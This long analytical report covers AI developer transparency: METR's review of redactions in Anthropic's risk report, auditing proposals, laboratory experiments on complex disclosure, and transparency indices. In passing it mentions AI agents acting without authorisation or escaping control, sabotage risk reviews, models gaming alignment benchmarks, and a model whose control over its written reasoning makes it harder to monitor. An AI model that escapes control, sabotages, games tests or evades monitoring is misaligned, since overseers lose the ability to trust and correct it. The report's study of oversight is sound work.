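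METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

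In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

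Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, since its estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about whether the true value was below it. Even an expert could not have learned this from the public report.

### Trusting the evaluator instead

Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more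 than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse. This is a serious argument, because METR is worried about a faster race. But the same redactions protect both the public and Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

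Trusting an evaluator can still be much better than trusting a developer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is below some danger threshold. A developer with a product to sell might report that the model is below the threshold 95% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it is not. The developer's report should then raise the reader's probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. An evaluator with less at stake might give the same report 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so the evaluator's report should raise the reader's probability from 50% to about 82%.

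Those percentages are invented, and real readers have to guess them. Because the evidence is redacted, they can't check METR's reasoning and have to decide how far to trust METR from its terms of work and its record. Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates but depends on them for access. Its record includes unfavorable findings. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

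Readers are also still relying on Anthropic, because METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied. An evaluator can see extensive records and still be unaware of others.

The terms of these external reviews vary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. The power to veto makes a series of published reviews less informative, because the most critical ones might never appear. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced a new arrangement with more access for independent evaluators.

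Heavy redaction is also avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger of AI agents acting without authorisation inside the companies. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because explaining how an agent might escape control helps a competitor less than explaining how to speed up research.

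### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

Six weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that people were talking about verification too soon. Verifying the claims that companies now make can't improve safety policies much, she wrote, because most are "far too high-level and imprecise" to prove or disprove. She was writing about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems undermine or escape human control.

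Her argument has three main premises. First, there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Second, companies' claims are too vague to verify, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Third, reducing the risk durably will probably require industry-wide technical standards, which nobody can write without a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well those efforts work.

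Cotra concludes that companies and outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She calls this *evidence transparency*. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement on every hard scientific question. Rival companies could copy safety methods that worked, outside scientists could join the discussion, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

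*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for auditing. It proposes that independent experts with deep, secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against standards. Several contributors work at METR, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups.

Cotra's premise about measurement is convincing for loss of control but not for everything an auditor might examine. Brundage and colleagues also cover misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor could already check whether a company restricts access to its model weights as it claims, using much the same methods as penetration testers (specialists hired to break into computer systems). For loss of control, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them from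 gaming. This would help with models trained to do well on known tests, but auditors can't choose a good measure if nobody has invented one.

Her premise about vague claims is only partly right. "Low rather than very low", Anthropic's September grade for misalignment risk, is as vague as she says. But "not yet by a factor of 2" was precise enough for METR to test and dispute, and an auditor who could see the logs could test the 0.01% figure too. Brundage and colleagues also partly answer her objection, because their auditors would both check claims and compare what a company does with its own policies, the law and best practice. That comparison works when a policy is specific. Where best practice doesn't exist yet, auditors would have nothing firm to compare with, and Cotra's objection would still apply. Audits might still lead to more precise claims, since a company that expects one has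 a reason to write claims it can defend.

The sharpest disagreement is about how much of an audit to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. They would give the full audit report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. METR's November assessment partly supports them, because it shows how much a company may insist on redacting even when it invites the evaluators in. It also partly supports Cotra, because hardly any outsiders can examine its conclusions, which are of great public importance. METR says the report did not achieve evidence transparency.

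Brundage and colleagues address trust in auditors mainly through institutions, proposing accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. Such a body could see evidence that the public can't, but it would take time to set up, and METR's readers have to decide whom to believe now. Publishing evidence doesn't require a new institution, but the company has to agree to it.

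Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. METR's assessment of Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since METR had deep access but examined only one question.

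That assessment also suggests that the order of events matters less than Cotra implies. METR set out to check a claim and produced some of the best evidence available on how quickly AI research is accelerating in the process. The choice between verifying claims and gathering evidence is more pressing when staff are scarce, because two and a half people who spend eleven weeks confirming that a company followed a vague policy can't use that time to find out whether the policy works.

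### What an auditor has to disclose

An audit report is itself a published claim that somebody may want to check. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers on evaluation and interviewed 10 experts to work out what such a report should contain. They settled on six kinds of information:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and what would make the findings out of date
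- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how the company chose them and who paid them
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

Throughout, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 got zero for selection and payment, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes. The main advantage of these outside evaluators is their independence,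 and their reports gave readers no information for judging it.

METR's November assessment is much better in this respect. Readers can learn how many people worked on it and for how long, what they saw, that Anthropic didn't pay them, and what Anthropic was entitled to remove. These facts take little effort to publish or read, and they help readers judge how credible METR is. But readers can't recalculate METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

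An auditor who has seen both versions of a redacted document can also report whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one. In 2025, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In November 2026, METR compared the public and private versions of the August report and revealed the difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and a private estimate just below it. Anyone can understand this difference, though no outsider could have found it without seeing the private version.

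Staufer and colleagues grade only how thoroughly a report covers these points. An auditor could get full marks for the item on independent review by saying there was none and giving a reason. Brundage and colleagues would therefore add rules about conduct, such as standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

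### The audits due by December 31, 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make them binding.

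The companies met officials on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same day, they are to announce a process for introducing controls that monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The latest report, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), dates from December 6, 25 days before the deadline for hiring auditors.

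The auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist, which is close to what Cotra meant by putting the cart before the horse. They could help draft the standards during that month, but then they would be auditing against rules they had helped write. The terms CNA reports include no minimum level of access, no duty to publish findings and no test of independence, so "monitor model safety" could describe either an AAL-2 audit or a consultant reading the system card.

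Hiring an auditor also means paying it. METR doesn't accept payment, so a company that wanted METR would need a different arrangement. An auditor that does accept payment has a reason to keep its client happy, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. An auditor hired on December 31 would also have only about a month before the boards' reviews are due, while METR needed eleven weeks to examine one question at one company.

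## Whether complexity can do the work of withholding

A developer with bad news about a model can keep quiet or publish the news in a form that few people will understand. Economists have a famous argument that keeping quiet shouldn't help, because people will assume the worst. In laboratory experiments, people have found it harder to infer bad news from complexity than from silence, although the same reasoning seems to apply to both.

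### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and economists call it *unravelling*. Suppose ten companies sell products of quality 1 to 10, one at each level. Each can prove its quality to buyers or stay silent, and each wants buyers to rate it as highly as possible. If buyers assume that a silent company is average, they will rate it 5.5, so the companies at 6 to 10 gain by disclosing. The silent companies are then those at 1 to 5, whose average is 3, so the companies at 4 and 5 now gain by disclosing too.

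| Companies still silent | Their average quality | Companies that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Every company except the worst has disclosed, though no law required it to. The worst company has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers correctly infer from its silence that it rates a 1.

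The result depends on three main assumptions: buyers can check what companies disclose, disclosure is free, and buyers are sceptical about silence. Buyers must also know that a silent company has the information. If disclosing costs a company as much as one point of quality, those at 1, 2 and 3 stay silent, because disclosing would leave them with at most 2, which they get anyway by staying silent. The same three stay silent if disclosure is free but a third of buyers always assume that a silent company is average. Those buyers rate it 5.5 and the others rate it 2, so its mean rating is about 3.2, more than any of the three would get by disclosing.

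Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, model buyers like these, who don't consider why a company is silent. They cite the American salad dressing market, where it was mostly low-fat brands that printed their fat content until a law in the 1990s required every brand to. Fattier dressings then lost market share, so shoppers can't have fully worked out what the missing labels meant.

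Silence is common in AI too, even where the law forbids it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Of the five summaries they could review, mostly from open-source developers, four met the legal standard. A reader needn't conclude that the silent companies have the worst data, because disclosure could help their competitors, and copyright holders could use it against them.

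### An experiment with long sums

Suppose that every company has to publish its true quality but can choose how hard its report is to read. If buyers assume that a company with a difficult report is of average quality, the better companies will write simple reports to stand out. The average quality of the companies with difficult reports then falls, and the unravelling continues until only the worst company wants to write a difficult report. This version needs the additional assumption that every company could have written a simple report.

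*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested the prediction on 294 people, most of them undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired them at random, made one the sender and the other the receiver, and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. Senders couldn't lie, but they could present the number as a single figure or as up to 20 figures that added up to it. A sender with a 3 could show a plain 3, or a table of 20 positive and negative numbers totalling 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more for high guesses, and both knew this. After each round, both saw the true number, the length of the report and the guess.

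| Secret number | Senders using 15 to 20 figures | Senders using 1 to 5 figures | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 11% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 25% | 45% | 6.0 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

Senders used more than five figures in 57% of reports, most often when the secret number was low. If the unravelling argument were right, nearly every sender with a 2 or more would have used a single figure. When a report had 20 figures, the secret number averaged 3.5 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.1. Jin and colleagues calculate that senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than if receivers had always known the number, and senders with a 10 about 4% less. The 71% is large partly because a known 2 earned so little.

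Senders improved with practice. When they had a 10, they cut their reports from an average of 5.8 figures in the first ten rounds to 2.5 in the last ten, and when they had a 1, they lengthened them from 14.5 to 16.0. Receivers also improved, but their average error on reports of 15 or more figures fell only from 1.3 to 1.0.

Some overestimating was unavoidable because receivers could not guess below 1, so any mistake about a 1 was too high and helped the sender. Jin and colleagues therefore built a model of receivers who make ordinary arithmetic mistakes but allow for them perfectly. For long reports of low numbers, the model predicted an average overestimate of 0.71, close to the actual 0.77. For middling numbers, it predicted that receivers would guess 0.18 too low, but they guessed 0.10 too high.

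That second difference is small but important. If senders with middling numbers had expected low guesses, they would have had a reason to switch to simple reports, and the unravelling could have begun. Because receivers guessed slightly too high, these senders could keep using complex reports, and this made it easier for senders with very low numbers to hide among them.

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the subjects to estimate the average number behind reports of 16 to 20 figures. Only 12.6% were naive about complexity, meaning they overestimated it. The average answer was 2.5 and the true average was 3.6, so as a group the subjects were too suspicious. Yet during the game the same people had guessed an average of 4.2 when they saw such reports.

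The most likely explanation is that readers trusted their own arithmetic too much. In a paid test of four sums of 20 numbers each, 33.8% of the 160 participants overestimated how many they had got right. Someone who quickly adds up a long report and gets 7 ought to suspect a mistake, because senders rarely use long reports for a 7. An overconfident person guesses 7 anyway. When Jin and colleagues added this overconfidence to their model, its prediction for middling numbers rose from 0.18 too low to 0.02 too high. Adding naivety alone raised it only to 0.15 too low.

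They also told 70 of the subjects how likely each answer was before giving them another test. These subjects still overestimated a 1 by 0.95 and a 2 by 0.82 on average, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 in the game. The improvement could easily be due to chance in such a small group, so it is unclear how much a warning helps.

### The same game with silence

Jin, Luca and Martin's earlier experiment, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), gave senders a number from 1 to 5 and let them either reveal it or say nothing. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet was profitable because receivers weren't suspicious enough. They realised that hardly anyone disclosed a 1, but underestimated how often people disclosed a 2 or 3.

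Some of the 324 subjects learned the true number and the sender's choice after every round, and their behaviour eventually settled into the pattern that Grossman and Milgrom predicted. Without this feedback, subjects never reached that pattern, even after 45 rounds. Telling one group near the end how often senders had disclosed each number wasn't enough either. People seem to have needed to find out promptly and repeatedly that they had been wrong to trust a sender's silence.

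The same kind of feedback didn't stop senders gaining from complexity. The comparison isn't perfect, because the complexity experiment had ten possible numbers instead of five and ended after 30 rounds, when receivers were still improving. But the difference makes sense, because a receiver who faces silence only has to learn to guess low. With a long sum, the receiver has to weigh a general suspicion against a specific answer that looks correct, and will sometimes be right to trust the answer.

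Withholding leaves people aware that they don't know something, while a disclosure that is hard to understand or verify can leave them believing something false. Complexity may hide bad news from experienced readers better than silence does. Someone who reads page 15 of the September Claude card and wrongly concludes that Anthropic ran every biological test on the finished model is worse off than someone who knows they don't have the answer.

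Complexity also hides information less securely than silence, because anyone with a calculator could have worked out the secret number exactly. Jin and colleagues suggest a future experiment offering receivers a calculator for a fee, and they expect overconfident people to undervalue it. If the same is true of system cards, the readers who most need an intermediary's help will be among the least willing to pay for it.

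Readers of system cards get feedback more slowly and less consistently than participants in either experiment did. A company that misjudges a model's risks after reading its card may not find out for months, or ever. Silence and complexity could therefore both work for longer in AI than they did in the laboratory.

### Readers who know their limits

Complexity can be useful to a company even if readers make no systematic mistakes. Bloomfield (2002), in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, proposes that the harder a statistic is to extract from public data, the less fully market prices reflect it. This follows from models in which every investor is rational. Suppose a share seems to be worth $100 based on what everyone knows, but a footnote implies that it is worth $90. If the investors who work through the footnote account for 40% of the weight in the market price,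 and the rest don't change their estimate, the price will be $96. A clearer footnote would bring it closer to $90. Public trading in Anthropic's shares would let researchers test this by comparing how the price responds to facts in a system card's summary with how it responds to equally important facts deep inside the card.

Di Maggio and Pagano (2014), in *Financial Disclosure and Market Transparency with Costly Information Processing*, examine who benefits when information is public but hard to use. Their model has speculators, who are good at processing information, and hedgers, who are not. If the seller of an asset publishes nothing, neither group knows much about it, but if the seller publishes complicated data, speculators understand the data better, so disclosure widens the gap between the two groups. Hedgers then worry that speculators have already examined and rejected any asset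 still on sale, so they offer less for it. Speculators offer less too, because they know the seller will struggle to find other buyers.

The seller can therefore lose money by disclosing. But disclosure also helps hedgers avoid expensive mistakes, which makes them more willing to buy, so the price can rise or fall overall. Sellers can also disclose more than is good for society, because they don't fully account for the effort hedgers spend reading the disclosures. Di Maggio and Pagano find that when this effort is very large, it can be best to let only skilled investors buy.

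For AI, the model suggests that a bank with its own testing team would gain more from a 200-page card than a small business would, even if both learned something. Under the model, developers also have a reason to dislike complexity, because less expert customers who know they can't follow a card may wait to see what better-informed customers do, or pay less.

### Whether AI developers gain from complexity

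A developer can gain from complexity as Jin and colleagues' senders did only if it has news that it wants people to underrate. Developers do have such news, since their own system cards report misbehaviour and failed safeguards. But their interests are more mixed than those of the senders, who always wanted a higher guess. A score showing that a model outperforms virologists alarms a regulator, but a pharmaceutical company might see it as a reason to buy. Developers therefore have good reason to make such results easy to find.

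For complexity to work like withholding, readers' mistakes must also favour the developer, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In another study, *Disclosure Readability and the Sensitivity of Investors' Valuation Judgments to Outside Information*, as reported by the finance publication CFO, people valued a company lower when its disclosure was harder to read, even when they didn't consult other sources. One probable reason is that managers had a harder time convincing them that things would improve. A system card is more like that company's report than like a column of figures, and Jin and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether overconfidence matters for difficult language. Some misreadings of system cards also make the developer look worse. For example, a reader who mistook a Claude model's escape rate in scenarios designed to encourage escape for its rate in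 ordinary use would judge Anthropic too harshly.

In the experiment, each receiver worked alone under time pressure. Readers of system cards can share what they find, and some read the cards on behalf of others. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were, without testing the models. Once a skilled reader has published a finding, a developer gains little from having made it hard to extract, at least among people who see the analysis. Most end-users don't know what a system card is, so for them it matters more whether journalists report the finding.

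Finally, complexity amounts to withholding only if the developer could have conveyed the same information more simply. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, explain why that may not be possible. In their model, a manager can publish a simple statement that loses some information, a complex one that experts find more informative, or a complex one padded with irrelevant detail. Readers without expertise can see that a statement is complex but can't tell whether it is informative or padded. Managers with very good news choose the informative complex statement so that experts will appreciate the news, those with very bad news choose the padded one, and those with moderate news choose the simple one.

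Their prediction changes if a plain statement would convey more to the average reader than a technical one. Suppose 30% of readers can follow the technical version, while a plain version would get the message across 60% of the time. A company with good news would then choose the plain version, and readers could reasonably treat complexity as a warning. If 70% of readers could follow the technical version and the plain one got the message across only 50% of the time, a company with excellent news would choose the technical version.

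This distinction helps readers judge particular passages in a system card. Anthropic could say which version of a model it tested in one plain sentence, so it has little excuse for spreading the answer over eight pages. It couldn't explain how it elicited a model's best performance on an RNA design task that briefly without leaving out details that specialists need.

Aghamolla and Smith also compared companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019 with the stock market's reaction to their earnings. The companies with the best and worst news wrote the least readable reports, but the differences were slight. The averages for all ten groups of companies fell between roughly 19.5 and 19.7 on the Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (Bertomeu 2023) offers a different model, in which simple disclosures signal good news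 and investors distrust complex ones. Economists therefore disagree about whether complexity is bad news even in company accounts, which they have studied for decades.

AI developers probably gain from some confusing passages, but nobody has shown that they gain from the complexity of their system cards as a whole. Complexity may even make them more candid, since a developer that puts an embarrassing result on page 150 might have left it out of a ten-page card. In the example of the ten companies, a third of buyers assumed that a silent company was average, and the companies at 1, 2 and 3 stayed silent. Suppose that half of all buyers also ignore what companies disclose and rate every company that discloses 5.5. The worst company would then get an average rating of 3.25 by disclosing, slightly more than the 3.2 it would get by staying silent, so all ten would disclose. Hirshleifer and colleagues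 reach the same general result, that companies disclose more when people are more likely to overlook what they disclose.

### Innocent reasons for a long card

System cards have grown partly because they cover more. According to Workroom Productions, the Mythos Preview card included subjects such as honesty and evasion, a psychologist's analysis, and the model's responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt. All this would not fit into the six pages of assessment in the Claude 3.5 card. The tests are also harder to explain, because a model that works for hours with software tools can go wrong in more ways than one that answers a question.

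Developers also have little time for editing. Campsie and colleagues describe a week at the start of September 2026 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. A developer that wants its card ready on release day has to write up the final results while competitors are preparing their launches. The later corrections to test scores and a misattributed quotation suggest that the writing was rushed.

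Critics also contribute to the length of disclosures. Reed and colleagues' requests for sample questions and fuller explanations are sensible, but a developer that met all of them for every test would publish a much longer card. Bloomfield, in later work on accounting, blames excessive disclosure on rules that encourage companies to add material and never discourage it. He suggests that regulators could stop companies from giving less newsworthy disclosures more prominence than newsworthy ones. Such a rule would make a long document easier to use without shortening it.

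Readers therefore can't infer a developer's intent from the length of a card alone. A developer might publish 300 pages to bury a result or to satisfy every critic. A short card isn't evidence of candour either, because the easiest way to shorten one is to leave out the bad results.

### Evidence of motive

Researchers could learn more by pairing flattering and unflattering results that are equally technical and come from the same card, then timing how long people take to find and explain each. The times should be similar if the subject's difficulty is the only cause. If unflattering results consistently took longer, difficulty and haste would be poor explanations for the difference.

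Some important disclosures in the cards are prominent, and others are not. OpenAI put Astra's improved control over its written reasoning among the seven points at the top of its card, although this makes the model harder to monitor. Anthropic put its worse grade for misalignment risk on the first page of its summary, but listed a major change to Fable 5's safeguards below a spelling correction in the change log. People choose examples like these because they are striking, so they don't show how developers usually behave. The researchers would have to choose their pairs before knowing where each result appeared.

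Another approach is to estimate how complex a system card has to be. In a 2023 presentation, Aghamolla and Smith adjusted for necessary complexity by measuring the complexity of the questions analysts asked each company, and the pattern in the quarterly reports remained. For system cards, the best available comparison is probably an outside evaluator's account of the same topic. If METR or the UK AI Security Institute can explain a test clearly in two pages, the subject doesn't require ten confusing ones. The comparison is fair only if both accounts contain the same detail and both writers had the same amount of time.

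Deadlines are an easier explanation to test. If haste is the main cause, developers should clarify confusing passages in the weeks after release, when they are already revising the cards for other reasons, and should fix any problem somebody has pointed out in the next card. If a developer corrects scores and spelling but repeats the same ambiguous sentence in card after card, haste doesn't explain the ambiguity.

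Even that wouldn't prove intent, because a developer that never meant to confuse anyone may leave a confusing passage unchanged if it loses nothing by doing so. Outsiders would need to see drafts and internal messages to tell deliberate obfuscation from indifference, and developers withhold these.

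## How transparency is scored

A *transparency index* scores developers on which facts they have disclosed. Outsiders can record these disclosures, but they can't see why a developer wrote a confusing passage. The best-known index is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which academics at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The latest edition is the third, from December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented its results as news in October.

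### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Thirty-four are about what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Thirty are about the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each yes earns one point, so every indicator counts equally and the total is a score out of 100.

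Each indicator has notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. For the capabilities indicator, for instance, a company must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for late in training. In earlier editions, any clear description of several capabilities was enough, even an incomplete one. A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. If it trains its model on another firm's computers, it can earn the point for energy use by saying that it lacks the figure and naming the firm that has it.

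The team contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, using the companies' public documents and some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored all 13 companies on every question. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores and settled these by discussion. Finally, the team sent each company its provisional scores and invited a response. Scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points, mostly because companies clarified or added to their disclosures. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

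The final average was 40.7. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, scored between 26 and 46. Mistral got 18, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The paper gives two scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31), but only the higher ones fit the published average.

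The top three all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for this information. IBM, for example, disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, and only Writer gave a comparable figure.

Companies scored worst on disclosing what goes into their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Anthropic's report gives the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying the information is proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. All of this information is withheld, so the index is much better at measuring how much companies withhold than how hard their disclosures are to use.

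### Three averages that don't compare

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Smith and colleagues may be right that companies have not become more transparent, but the 17-point fall they cite is weak evidence for it.

The 2025 edition kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, reworked 36, making many of them stricter, and added 55. In 2023 the team scored companies on information they had already published, but in 2024 companies wrote their own reports. These contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise in scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports then fell from 74% to 30%.

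Writing the report seems to raise a company's score a great deal. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote one averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Companies that write reports may simply be more open, so Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that always leave public evidence when a company meets them, such as releasing a model's weights. The companies that wrote reports still did better, but only by 4.6 points to 3.5, so the reports probably account for much of the 29-point gap.

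Most of the 17-point fall in the average score comes from scoring different companies. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Two improved and seven got worse, and the published changes imply that their average fell by only five or six points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down further.

Comparing one company's answers to the same question across years is more reliable, and some of those answers got worse. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

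### Could outsiders repeat the tests?

Since 2025, the index has counted a test as reproducible only if the company has published its prompts and code.

| Subject of the tests | Companies that published results | Companies that also published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) | 1 (IBM) |
| Whether safeguards work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) | 0 |

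Companies earned 19 points for publishing results and 3 for letting outsiders reproduce them. Anthropic and OpenAI published results of all three kinds but earned no points for reproducibility.

No company disclosed *train-test overlap*, meaning how much of a test was also in the model's training data. Without that information, an outsider who repeated a test and got the published score still wouldn't know whether the model had solved the problems or reproduced answers from its training data.

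The yes-or-no format also hides partial efforts. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, recorded that Google had open-sourced its tests of cyber skills and deceptive behaviour. Google got no point for reproducible risk tests, presumably because it had released only some of its tests or because its safety results came out late. A point for reproducibility shows only that outsiders could rerun a test, whether or not anyone has. IBM would keep its point even if a rerun gave a different score.

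### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues, who counted the section names in AI documentation, also built a scoring scheme called the AI Transparency Atlas. It rates how complete a model's documentation is, using only information anyone can find online. Unlike the FMTI, it gives some subjects more weight than others.

| Section | Weight | Subsections in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 9 |
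| Critical risk | 20% | 5 |
| Model details | 15% | 9 |
| Model data | 15% | 3 |
| Intended use | 10% | 3 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 3 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | 3 |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 1 |

Mamirov and colleagues write that the scheme has 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. The 36 weights add up to 100%, so the table is probably right and the text out of date. The training dataset has the largest weight, 7%. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception each get 4%, and energy use gets 1%.

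For each subsection, a program writes search queries and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the passages separately and label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The program uses the majority label and adds up the weighted results. Mamirov and colleagues don't specify how much credit "mentioned" gets or what happens when all three models choose different labels.

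Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total, whereas the FMTI took its team a year. But Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking the program's labels against human ones, which makes the scores hard to trust. Wan and colleagues found that their AI agent sometimes returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and that often only an expert could tell.

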